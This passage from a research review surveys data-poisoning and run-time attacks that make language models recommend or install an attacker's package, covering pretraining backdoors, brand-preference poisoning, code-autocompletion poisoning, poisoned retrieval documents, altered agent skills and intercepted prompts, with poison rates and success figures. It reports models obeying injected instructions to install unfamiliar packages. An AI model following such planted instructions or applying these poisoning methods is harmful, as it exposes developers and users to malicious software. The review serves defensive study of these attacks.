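A file that gets into one dataset can spread to others, because dataset builders reuse each other's work. The code in *Common Corpus* (2025) comes from the first two versions of The Stack, so a model can learn from files in The Stack even if its developers never crawled GitHub. Issues and pull requests are the nearest equivalent to website comments in code training, since people outside a project often write them. The third version of The Stack leaves them out, but other collections supply them. The training mix in *OctoLong* (2026) includes 2.3 million samples of these discussions.

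### The missing estimate for code

None of these works estimates the chance that text placed in a repository, a package's documentation or a programming tutorial ends up in a training set, and HALFLIFE's 0.13% is a poor substitute for such an estimate.

Tutorials and online documentation are web pages, so the same kind of calculation would apply to them, but the rates could be quite different. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) describe a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens, with filters they tuned by hand to keep as much mathematics and code as possible. A page about parsing dates in Python might be more likely to get into that dataset than the average page with comments is to get into Dolma 3.

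The first factor is different for repositories, because account holders can write what they like in their own and don't need to find a page that accepts text from strangers. The totals for The Stack v3 give only a rough idea of the other factors. Of the 224 million repositories crawled, 173 million (77%) contributed something to the training set, but only 15.9 of the 113.7 terabytes (14%) were kept. Near-duplicates account for only about 14 terabytes of the loss. Later filtering, which includes caps on bulky formats such as HTML and JSON, removed most of the rest.

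A planted passage's chance of inclusion could be much higher or lower than either percentage, because processing removes some kinds of file far more often than others. Still, both percentages are so far above HALFLIFE's 0.13% that it would be unwise to treat that figure as a ceiling for code. Researchers could measure the real rate without publishing anything harmful by inserting marked text into stored copies of repositories and running them through the same steps. The unfiltered version of The Stack v3 keeps the discarded near-duplicates and records which group each belongs to, so much of the necessary data is already public.

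## Pretraining experiments on how much planted text changes a model

The effect of planted text on a model depends on how much of it there is, what behaviour it teaches, how much clean text is in the training set and what post-training follows. None of the pretraining experiments described here planted a package name, so their relevance depends on how closely the behaviour they planted resembles recommending one.

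### Which planted behaviours survive post-training

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They then post-trained the models on only clean data, first with fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

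Three of the four planted behaviours survived safety training. Some models still produced gibberish for every prompt that contained a trigger. Models poisoned to repeat their instructions still did so, which could expose a company's private prompt. Those with more than a billion parameters leaked more than unpoisoned models did under a hand-written attack. Safety training overwrote the fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, although the trigger still often made the answers incoherent.

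Belief manipulation is the behaviour closest to recommending a package, and the only surviving one that needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers against Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons in which the planted answer was false. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison, used 40 in the poisoned data and kept 10 for testing. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than unpoisoned models did in both product and factual comparisons.

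However, they tested these preferences only at a poison rate of 0.1%. The 100 comparisons apparently split the poisoned text, so each had about a million tokens, or 20,000 passages of 50 tokens promoting one product. They tried lower rates only for gibberish, where 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% and 0.001% still had a clear effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how little text would be enough to shift a preference.

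### The 250-document result

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models require more poisoned text, because developers train them on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share matters. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of the runs, including all runs of the two largest models, used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given computing budget.

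Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with three repeats of each combination of model size, data size and number of poisoned documents.

The experiments measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. If adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The proportion of planted text in the training data made little difference. The 13-billion-parameter model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035%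 for the smallest.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish after a trigger is very easy, though, because any random string counts as a success. To recommend a chosen package, the model has to learn the exact name and give it in answers to ordinary questions that contain no trigger.

Souly and colleagues recognised that gibberish is a special case and also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the training data. Switching to German is a more specific change than producing gibberish, but it still depends on a secret trigger. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples.

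They also post-trained only the model with the German backdoor, not the gibberish models. After they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost never worked. This result is only partly relevant to planted package names, because those examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who has never heard of a planted name has no reason to write examples that correct it.

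### A preference between two real brands

Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoning at rates as low as 0.001% could give a model a preference that needs no trigger. They pretrained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison in each run promoted one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that praised the promoted company for qualities such as safety, price and comfort. They planted 40 of these and kept 20 for testing. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples.

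The test compared the probability of an answer favouring the promoted company with that of the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% would mean no preference, and the unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score, averaged over the three pairs.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
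|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, every model shifted towards the promoted company. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.001% poison raised the score from 52.5% to 63.7%. More poison raised scores only up to a point. No model scored above 74%, even when 0.1% of tokens were poison, so the preference for the company was only partial.

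Fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.3 points of its 11.2-point shift. With a hundred times as much poison, it kept only 2.6 points. Each pair had 20 test questions, and Graf and colleagues report no repeat runs, so differences of two or three points could be mostly noise.

These results come from poison formatted as a conversation with user and assistant labels, a format that is rare in web comments. When the researchers removed the labels, 0.1% poison still shifted the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, by 18.2 points before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the shift was −0.3 points, so the model kept no measurable preference.

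### How much text 0.001% is

A rate of 0.001% sounds tiny, but it is a share of a very large number. The training set for the 1.3-billion-parameter model contained

$$1.3 \text{ billion} \times 40 = 52 \text{ billion tokens}$$

and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per passage, this comes to roughly 10,000 short passages. Since the poison for each pair consisted of only 40 different texts, each must have appeared about 260 times. The 65-million-parameter model trained on 2.6 billion tokens, so the same rate gave it only 26,000 tokens of poison, or about 520 passages.

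The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens, or about 8,400 50-token passages. If they were 50-token comments instead, they would total 12,500 tokens, about 3% as much.

Graf and colleagues nevertheless use 250 as the target when they estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to try. They assume that a page with one short planted comment affects a model as much as a document with hundreds of tokens of gibberish. This might be true if the number of times a model sees planted text matters more than the length of each piece, but neither research group tested it. An attacker planting package names also has to teach the model something other than gibberish, so 250 is a doubtful target for that attack.

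### Count against share

How hard it is to poison a larger training set depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of passages or a fixed share of the data. If a fixed number is enough, a larger training set offers more places to plant them at no extra effort. If a fixed share is necessary, the attacker must plant more text as the training set grows.

Graf and colleagues' experiment can't settle this. With $r$ for the poison rate and $N$ for the number of parameters, the amount of poison in tokens is

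$$P = r \times 40N$$

For any one model, raising the rate tenfold also raises the count tenfold, so their effects can't be separated. Comparing models at the same rate doesn't separate them either, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model receives 20 times as much poison as the 65-million-parameter model. At a rate of 0.001%, the shift before fine-tuning was 3.0 points in the smaller model and 11.2 points in the larger one. The difference could be due to the extra poison, or to larger models learning more from each passage.

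Comparing runs with similar counts of poisoned tokens doesn't show whether the shift depends on the count or the share. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each received somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, which suggests that the count matters. But the 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% received 600,000 and shifted by 16.0 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001% received 520,000 and shifted by only 11.2, a larger gap than the difference in count would suggest. Model size also differs in both comparisons, so neither isolates the effect of the share.

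Souly and colleagues trained their 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of clean data, without changing the number of poisoned documents, and the backdoor worked about equally well. They also added poison to Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. Four batches of poison were enough each time. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

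They then searched for simple equations that fit these results. The equation for pretraining left out the size of the dataset altogether. For fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed, $\beta$, grew with the size of the dataset, $n$, roughly as

$$\beta \sim \log \log n$$

which is extremely slow growth. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations could fit as well, but the measurements themselves are strong evidence that count matters more than share for a backdoor with a secret trigger.

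A simplified calculation shows why an ordinary question might be different. Suppose $p$ planted passages and $c$ clean passages answer the same question, and a model gives each answer as often as it appeared in training. The planted answer then comes up with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+c}$$

No clean text contains the secret trigger, so $c$ is zero and the fraction is 1 no matter how much clean data the developer adds. The attacker needs only enough passages for the model to learn the pattern. For a question about reading dates, $c$ is large and grows with the training set, so $p$ has to grow too.

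Real models don't reproduce training frequencies exactly. They often give the most common answer every time, which would make a rare planted name appear even less often. But if the calculation is roughly right, the effect of a planted package name depends on its share of the text about one programming task, which could be far higher than its share of the whole training set. Tasks that few people write about would need the least poisoned text.

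None of the experiments tests this directly. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates damage to the poison rate by an approximate power law, but it measures a general loss of quality on clean text, not a planted behaviour.

### Whether larger models keep more or less of the poison

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models tended to keep less of the planted shift after fine-tuning. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, the 709-million-parameter model 4%, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 14%. Commercial assistants are far larger than any model tested, so if the decline continues with size, fine-tuning could remove a preference planted through web text before anyone uses the model. Five small models are too few to establish that, and retention did not fall steadily even among them.

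A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Because the amount of data was the same for each model, the count and share of the poison were too, and only model size varied. The poison taught the models to issue a fixed harmful command when a trigger appeared. The researchers then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

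With 0.1% poison and a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, 13.1% of test prompts produced the command in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. A prompt counts if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, so the chance in a single attempt is lower. Writing the poison in a different style of document cut the largest model's rate with the natural trigger from 92.7% to 3.2%.

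At a much lower poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. This result came from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the exact figure is unreliable. The model never issued the command on the same tasks without the rare string.

Three of the experiments include a run with about half a million tokens of poison, which allows a rough comparison.

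| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens of poison | Share of training data | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after a trigger | Reliable, but no post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Fixed command after a trigger | 1.4% of prompts after post-training, with 32 attempts each |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | Preference for a brand, no trigger | +11.2 points before fine-tuning, +2.3 after |

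The models, data and measurements differ too much for an exact ranking, but similar amounts of poison clearly had very different effects. The 250-document figure comes from the easiest behaviour in the table and a model without post-training. Hu and colleagues wrongly cite that work, by Souly and colleagues, as evidence that planted behaviour survives post-training. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether it survives realistic post-training.

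Nobody has explained why size helped the planted command and seemed to hurt the planted preference. One possibility is that clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so it does little to change how a model responds to it. Chat data, however, probably teaches models to compare companies even-handedly, which would push a preference for Boeing back towards 50%. If that is the reason, a package recommendation might survive better than a brand preference, because developers want a coding assistant to name a specific package.

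### Teaching a name that does not yet exist

A made-up package such as `no such parser` could be easier to teach a model about than the familiar companies in the preference experiment, because it has no reputation to overcome. Experiments with fictional facts give some support for this.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added 2,048 facts about invented entities to pretraining data, for example that a certain company sells silver-plated bicycles. They varied the wording and controlled how many documents mentioned each fact, from none to 1,000 per language in the main experiments. On multiple-choice questions, models scored at about chance for facts they had never seen. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents, so each additional document helped less than the one before.

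A thousand documents is far fewer than the 10,000 passages that shifted a brand preference by 11 points. The comparison is loose, because the documents were probably longer, and the smaller of the two models in this study had 360 million parameters and trained on much less data. More importantly, picking the right answer from a list is easier than writing it unprompted. The invented company also had no rivals in silver-plated bicycles, whereas a package for reading dates has several well-known ones, so a model could learn what `no such parser` does and still recommend a different one.

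The facts hardly transferred between languages. In the smaller English–Arabic model, a document in the other language helped the model answer a question only 0.9% as much as a document in the same language as the question. Package names may transfer better, since programmers write them in the same letters everywhere and Gaber and colleagues found that shared tokens help facts transfer.

Whether a model learns a fact depends on more than how often the fact appears. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding relevant documents to pretraining data makes a model more likely to learn a fact but doesn't guarantee it. In *LMEnt* (2025), models learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times.

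Varying the planted text also helps. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models learned invented facts better from diverse documents than from structured lists. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model 20 invented facts one after another. By the end, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first 19 facts if it had learned them from repeated statements, and 36.8% if from varied examples. Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 texts hundreds of times or more when training their larger models, so more varied poison might have left a more durable preference than they measured.

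A model's existing knowledge may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) further trained eight pretrained models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, using 1,000 statements for each fact. The models then gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8 to 100% of cases. Such concentrated training after pretraining favours an attacker more than scattering a few passages through a web crawl does.

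The models acted on the false capitals much less often. Tian and Rizoiu had them play a game in which they answered yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule used their answers to pick one of eight capitals. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements. In other tests, some models wrote the false claim even though the true answer had scored higher. Comparing two prepared answers, as Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did, can therefore overstate or understate what a model will do when it writes freely.

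The remaining difficulty is getting the model to reproduce the package name exactly. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Afterwards, 15 of 36 answers to open questions about the fires included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. But the models could still repeat the story without reproducing the false number. A package name is more like the number, because a model that has learned only that some little-known package reads dates well can't direct anyone to the attacker's upload.

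Models can still learn to reproduce exact strings from planted text. Hu and colleagues planted a command that included a fixed web address, and a second language model judged that 98.5% of the commands their models issued after the naturally occurring trigger would have run as written. Those models were trained on 100 million tokens of poison for that single command, about 200 times the amount in the 0.001% run on brand preferences.

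## Experiments that change which code or package a model suggests

The pretraining experiments planted gibberish, brand preferences and a fixed command. Other researchers have poisoned code models and examined the code those models wrote, which is closer to planting a package name. Most of them tried to make the model write insecure code, and only a few tried to make it import a package they had chosen. Most of the package results come from steering the model at run time instead of training it.

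### Autocompletion models

Research on poisoning code models began with autocompletion, the code editor feature that suggests what to type next. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained two autocompletion models on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. One used the GPT-2 design, an early language model with over 100 million parameters. The other, Pythia, was an older kind of network and is unrelated to the open Pythia model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

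The researchers added code files that used an unsafe setting where a programmer would normally choose a safe one. The three unsafe settings were ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in the encrypted data; SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections; and too few rounds of the calculation that turns a password into an encryption key. For each setting, 800 files contained the unsafe choice. The trigger was the point in ordinary code where a programmer picks the setting, so the attack needed no secret string.

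They then tested the models on 1,500 files from other repositories. The table gives the results for the GPT-2 model, which had all three sets of poison in its training data.

| Unsafe setting | Top suggestion before poisoning | Top suggestion after | Average probability after | In the top five before poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 0.0% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 60.9% | 91.2% |
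| Too few rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% | 24.5% | 96.6% |

The last column shows why these results don't transfer directly to package names. The unsafe settings were already among the clean model's five most likely suggestions in over 90% of cases, so the poison only had to raise their rank. For ECB and SSLv3, the test also removed any suggestion that the programming module didn't offer. A made-up package such as `no such parser` isn't among the model's likely suggestions to begin with, and nothing narrows down the alternatives.

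Results for the Pythia model were mixed. Poisoning raised the share of cases in which SSLv3 was among the top five suggestions from 4.2% to 93.4%, and made it the first suggestion in 39.5%. This result is more encouraging for an attacker because the model rarely suggested SSLv3 before poisoning. But the ECB poison that worked every time on GPT-2 never made ECB Pythia's first suggestion.

The bottom row of the table shows that a planted answer can be the model's first suggestion without being very probable. The low number of rounds was the first suggestion in 77.4% of cases, although its average probability was only 24.5%, because the remaining probability was spread over many other numbers. A planted package name could also come first if the model had no clear favourite for a task, but it would need a much higher probability where one package dominates.

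Poisoning barely affected the models' general performance. The poisoned GPT-2 models included the correct completion in their top five suggestions in 92.6 to 92.9% of cases, compared with 92.7% for the clean model. But when Schuster and colleagues tested other settings from the same two modules, the share of correct first suggestions fell from 41% to 29% for the connection module and from 60% to 50% for the encryption module. A general coding benchmark could therefore miss an attack that a test of related tasks would detect.

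### Mixing poison in or training on it directly

Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models directly on the poisoned files. This is model poisoning, because the attacker does the training, and the results show how much easier that access makes an attack. For the password setting, direct fine-tuning made the unsafe number GPT-2's first suggestion every time, with an average probability of 100%. Mixing the poison into the training data made it the first suggestion 77.4% of the time, with an average probability of 24.5%. For SSLv3, the two methods had almost the same effect on the first suggestion, but the average probability was 91.5% with direct fine-tuning and 60.9% with mixed data.

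An attacker who plants text on the web can only mix it with other training data, so experiments that train directly on poison probably overstate what such an attacker could achieve. The comparison between the two methods is imperfect because the model trained on mixed data learned all three unsafe settings at once, while each directly fine-tuned model learned one.

Some of the attacks tried to change suggestions for only one software project. This worked well with direct fine-tuning, but with mixed data the effect spread to other projects. GPT-2 then suggested ECB first in 49.5% of the target project's files and in 22.0% of other files. If planted package names spread in the same way, outsiders would also see the names meant for one company's programmers and could report them.

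Schuster and colleagues removed much of the poisoning's effect with fine-pruning, a defence in which they switched off the least active 80% of units in GPT-2's last layer and then fine-tuned the model on code they knew to be clean. The model had suggested ECB first in every case, and after fine-pruning it did so in none. SSLv3 fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. The defence also lowered top-five accuracy by about two percentage points for GPT-2 and seven for Pythia.

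The clean data in that defence came from the same kind of repositories as the original training data, so it presumably included code with safe settings. The equivalent for `no such parser` would be ordinary code that reads dates with real packages. A developer could train on plenty of such code without knowing the planted name, and this might weaken the attack.

### Longer code and a known share of poison

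A package name usually takes several tokens to write, unlike an ECB setting, which is a single choice from a list. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) planted longer pieces of insecure code, such as a call to an unsafe function for building web pages. They fine-tuned pretrained models of 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters on code, 0.2% of which was poisoned.

With the simplest form of poison, the smaller model gave at least one insecure completion for 41.9% of the relevant prompts in ten attempts and 56.9% in 50 attempts, averaged over four kinds of security flaw. A programmer who takes the first suggestion would see insecure code less often.

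The small gain from extra attempts is informative. Fifty attempts are five batches of ten, so if every prompt were equally vulnerable, the success rate would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.419)^5 \approx 0.93$$

or 93%, far above the measured 56.9%. The planted code must therefore come up easily for some prompts and rarely or never for others. Someone testing a model for a planted package name would learn more by asking many different questions than by repeating one question many times.

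Aghakhani and colleagues focused mainly on detection. They found that poison designed to get past scanners for insecure code could still work, although their best-hidden version succeeded about half as often. *Poison with Style* reports that a later attack, CodeBreaker (Yan and colleagues, 2024), used large language models to get past such scanners. These findings matter less for package names, because the scanners look for insecure code and a line that imports an unknown package contains none.

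### Larger models and a more powerful attacker

*Poison with Style* tested much larger models, but it also gave the attacker control of the training. The attacker fine-tunes an open model so that the formatting of a programmer's code triggers insecure completions, then publishes the model for others to download. The main target was a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters, and the attacker poisoned half of the examples in the final round of training.

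For each of five kinds of security flaw, the researchers had the model complete real scripts and checked the completions with CodeQL, a program that looks for known weaknesses. When the trigger was present, 35.3 to 95.2% of the poisoned model's completions had the flaw, compared with 0 to 4.2% of the original model's on the same scripts. Without the trigger, the poisoned model's rates were 1.1 to 9.5%.

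The poisoned models lost more of their ordinary coding ability than the paper suggests. It reports an average loss of 5.4%, but the listed scores for the five models average 6.0 percentage points below the original on HumanEval and 7.6 points below on MBPP, two standard sets of programming problems. The largest drop on HumanEval was 11.6 points, in the model with the lowest attack success rate.

The researchers' first attempt, which failed, is more informative about poisoning through the web than their successful attack. They mixed the poisoned dataset with more than 100,000 samples of ordinary code and trained on everything together, but the resulting models behaved much like the original. The dataset sizes imply that poisoned examples made up roughly 6 to 12% of the mixture, depending on the flaw. The attack worked when they trained on the ordinary code and the poisoned dataset in separate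 rounds, with the poisoned dataset last. It also worked, usually only a little less well, when they trained on the poisoned dataset alone.

They blame the imbalance between poisoned and benign examples. About 20,000 of the ordinary samples, or a fifth, had the same formatting as the trigger but normal completions, while roughly 7,000 to 16,000 examples were poisoned. The training data therefore contained more evidence against the planted behaviour than for it, which fits the idea that planted text has to compete with clean text about the same thing. Someone who plants text on web pages would face the same competition and could not arrange a separate round of training on the poison.

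Yet Chaudhari and colleagues made a model import their chosen library with a 1% share of poison. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap, but together they show that the overall share of poison poorly predicts whether an attack succeeds.

Fine-tuning on clean code did little to remove the effect of the formatting trigger. The researchers fine-tuned a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 secure scripts without the trigger. For one kind of flaw, the rate of flawed completions was 97.6% before and 97.8% after. The largest fall was from 72.4% to 60.2%. This differs sharply from the GPT-2 result, perhaps because training on scripts without the trigger doesn't change what the model does when the trigger appears. However, the attack also largely survived training on clean code in several common formatting styles, so a lack of relevant clean examples may not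 be the whole explanation.

Success in all these security attacks is measured differently from success in a package attack. Many different pieces of code can contain the same flaw, and CodeQL counts any of them, but a package attack succeeds only if the model writes one particular name exactly.

### Packages named in retrieved documents

In run-time steering, the package name appears in the model's input, so the model doesn't need to have learned it during training. Many coding assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents for pages related to the user's request and add the best matches to the prompt. The attack in *ImportSnare* adds poisoned programming documents to this collection and assumes that the model's training data was clean.

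The researchers built collections of Python, Rust and JavaScript code and tested models from the GPT-4, DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 families. The chosen packages imitated real libraries, under names that were either made up or taken from known malicious packages. An attempt counted as a success only if the chosen name appeared in an import statement, not just in a comment or explanation.

Success rates reached 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported the chosen package more than half the time for every Rust target, while rates for JavaScript were generally much lower. A name containing the word "malware" worked more than 30% of the time, so the models evidently didn't filter out packages with suspicious names.

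The researchers got these rates after poisoning every document that their sample questions turned up for a given library. For Python and Rust, more than half of the ten documents the assistant retrieved were typically poisoned, so the pages the model read mostly agreed with each other.

They also tried smaller amounts of poison with one popular Python library. The attack began to have an effect when more than 3% of the documents about the library were poisoned. That was 0.01% of the whole collection, since only about one in 300 documents was about the library. The 0.01% is similar to the poison rates in pretraining experiments, but it shouldn't be compared with them, because this attack relies on a search step, absent in pretraining, that picks out the relevant documents and gives them directly to the model.

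Without retrieved documents, the models strongly favoured well-known packages. The researchers asked two models 100 times each to complete a line that imports a machine-learning package. DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn every time and GPT-4o chose it 98 times. Making the models' choices more random hardly increased the variety. If a package name planted in training data competed with a popular library, it would have to overcome a preference this strong, whereas retrieved documents can override it in a single answer without changing the model.

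Misspelled library names worked less well than names that looked like official variants, because the models tended to correct the spelling. A similar problem could arise in training, since a model that has only partly learned an unfamiliar name may produce a more familiar one instead. A defence that looks only for misspellings of popular packages would miss the names that worked best.

### Packages named in agent skills

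A coding agent reads the same skills and similar instruction files for every task, whereas retrieved documents change with every question. Liu and colleagues altered skills so that agents would favour a chosen package during ordinary programming work. They assumed the attacker could not change the model, its training data or the user's request.

Their measure is useful because it covers more than import statements. For a skill $S$ and a set of ordinary requests $Q$, the targeted hallucination rate is

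$$\text{THR}(S) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \Pr\left[P \in \text{Deps}(M(S,q))\right]$$

Here $M(S,q)$ is the output of model $M$ given the skill $S$ and the request $q$, and $\text{Deps}$ is the set of packages the output imports, installs or lists as dependencies. The rate is the average chance that the attacker's package $P$ is in that set. An experiment on planted names could use the same formula with a poisoned model and no skill.

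Liu and colleagues report that the package appeared in the output at high rates for several open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder. They did not measure whether anyone installed it. They also found that altered skills worked across different models and kinds of task, and that the scanners they tried had difficulty recognising the altered files.

The word "hallucination" in the measure's name can mislead because the error comes from outside the model, in a file that someone wrote to make the agent recommend the package. The package may not exist when the agent recommends it, which does fit the usual definition. Deleting the file ends the attack, but it would not remove a package name that the model had learned in training.

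### Packages named in an altered prompt

Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026), in *AKRASIA*, gave the attacker still more access. They assumed the attacker intercepts the user's prompt, or runs a service that improves prompts, and adds instructions before the prompt reaches the model. They call this a backdoor, but it involves no training or other change to the models' weights.

One of the attacks altered the prompt to tell the model to install a package from TestPyPI, a separate registry for trying out uploads, and run it as part of an otherwise normal program. The researchers had written and uploaded the package themselves. The experiment therefore tested whether models would follow an instruction to install an unfamiliar package, not whether they would hallucinate a package name.

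The models solved competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The prompt included instructions to add the package only if a certain signal was present. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a second attack, in which the program itself was supposed to send the user's network address to a server.

| Model | Package attack, signal present | Package attack, signal absent | Network-address attack, signal present |
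|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.6% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.3% | 4.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.4% | 17.4% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.8% | 28.9% | 95.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never succeeded at the network-address attack but usually carried out the package attack, possibly because code that sends an address to a stranger's server looks suspicious, while installing a package is an ordinary step in programming. The harmful code was inside the package, where the models could not see it. If this explanation is right, training models to refuse to write malicious code will not protect users from malicious packages.

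The programs also continued to solve the set problems. With the package attack, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy was about 96% with or without the signal, and GPT-5.5's fell the most, from 94.9% to 88.2%. A user who checked only whether the program gave the right answer would usually have seen nothing wrong.

Chua and colleagues define the success rate as successful attacks divided by attempts and give no separate criterion for the package attack. The rates may therefore count programs that contained the installation step, whether or not the package ran. In either case, an environment that allowed packages only from approved sources would have blocked the installation, because the programs fetched the package from a registry other than the usual one.

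Run-time results from older models also may not apply to newer ones. In a multiple-choice test, one version of the altered prompt changed 47 to 98% of the answers from a 2023 release of GPT-4, depending on the signal, but only 2 to 6% of those from GPT-5.5. The rates in *ImportSnare* come from older models and might be lower now. However, GPT-5.5 still installed the package in most of the programming tasks.

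### Learning a name and reading it

Neither the fine-tuning experiments nor the run-time experiments cover the whole chain from web page to installed package. The fine-tuning experiments omit the crawler and the filters, and most also omit any later training resembling commercial post-training. The run-time experiments involve no training.

The run-time results make one condition in the chain more plausible, because they show that current models will write an unfamiliar package name exactly and build it into a working program. Remembering the name from training is a separate problem. When the instruction is in the prompt, the model can copy the name from a text of perhaps a few thousand tokens. A recommendation in pretraining data is one passage among billions of tokens, and training on it may happen months before anyone asks a relevant question.

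A direct test would combine features of the existing experiments. Researchers could train an open model on ordinary recommendations of a package name that nobody can register, varying the numbers of those recommendations and of clean texts about the same task. After realistic post-training, they could count how often the exact name appeared in the model's answers to open questions, as Liu and colleagues did with skills. The failed mixture in *Poison with Style* suggests that the amount of competing clean text is the most important variable.

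Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned a package name in training or read it in a search. The documents in a retrieval system often come from web crawls, as *ImportSnare* points out, so the same planted page could reach a model either way. If an assistant with web access recommends `no such parser`, it may have just found the page in a search. Asking again with search, skills and other added instructions turned off would help to distinguish the two. If the name still appears, it came from the model's weights, although the model may have invented it without seeing a planted page.

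## Cases observed in deployed models and registries

Commercial models sometimes recommend scam websites and nonexistent packages to real users. Outsiders can rarely trace a recommendation to its source because the companies that make these models keep their training data secret.

### Scam addresses in ordinary code

The closest documented parallel to a planted package name in commercial models is a scam site's web address in generated code. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models include such addresses in code when a programmer makes an innocent request. A program that sends a password or private key to one of these addresses gives it to the scammer.

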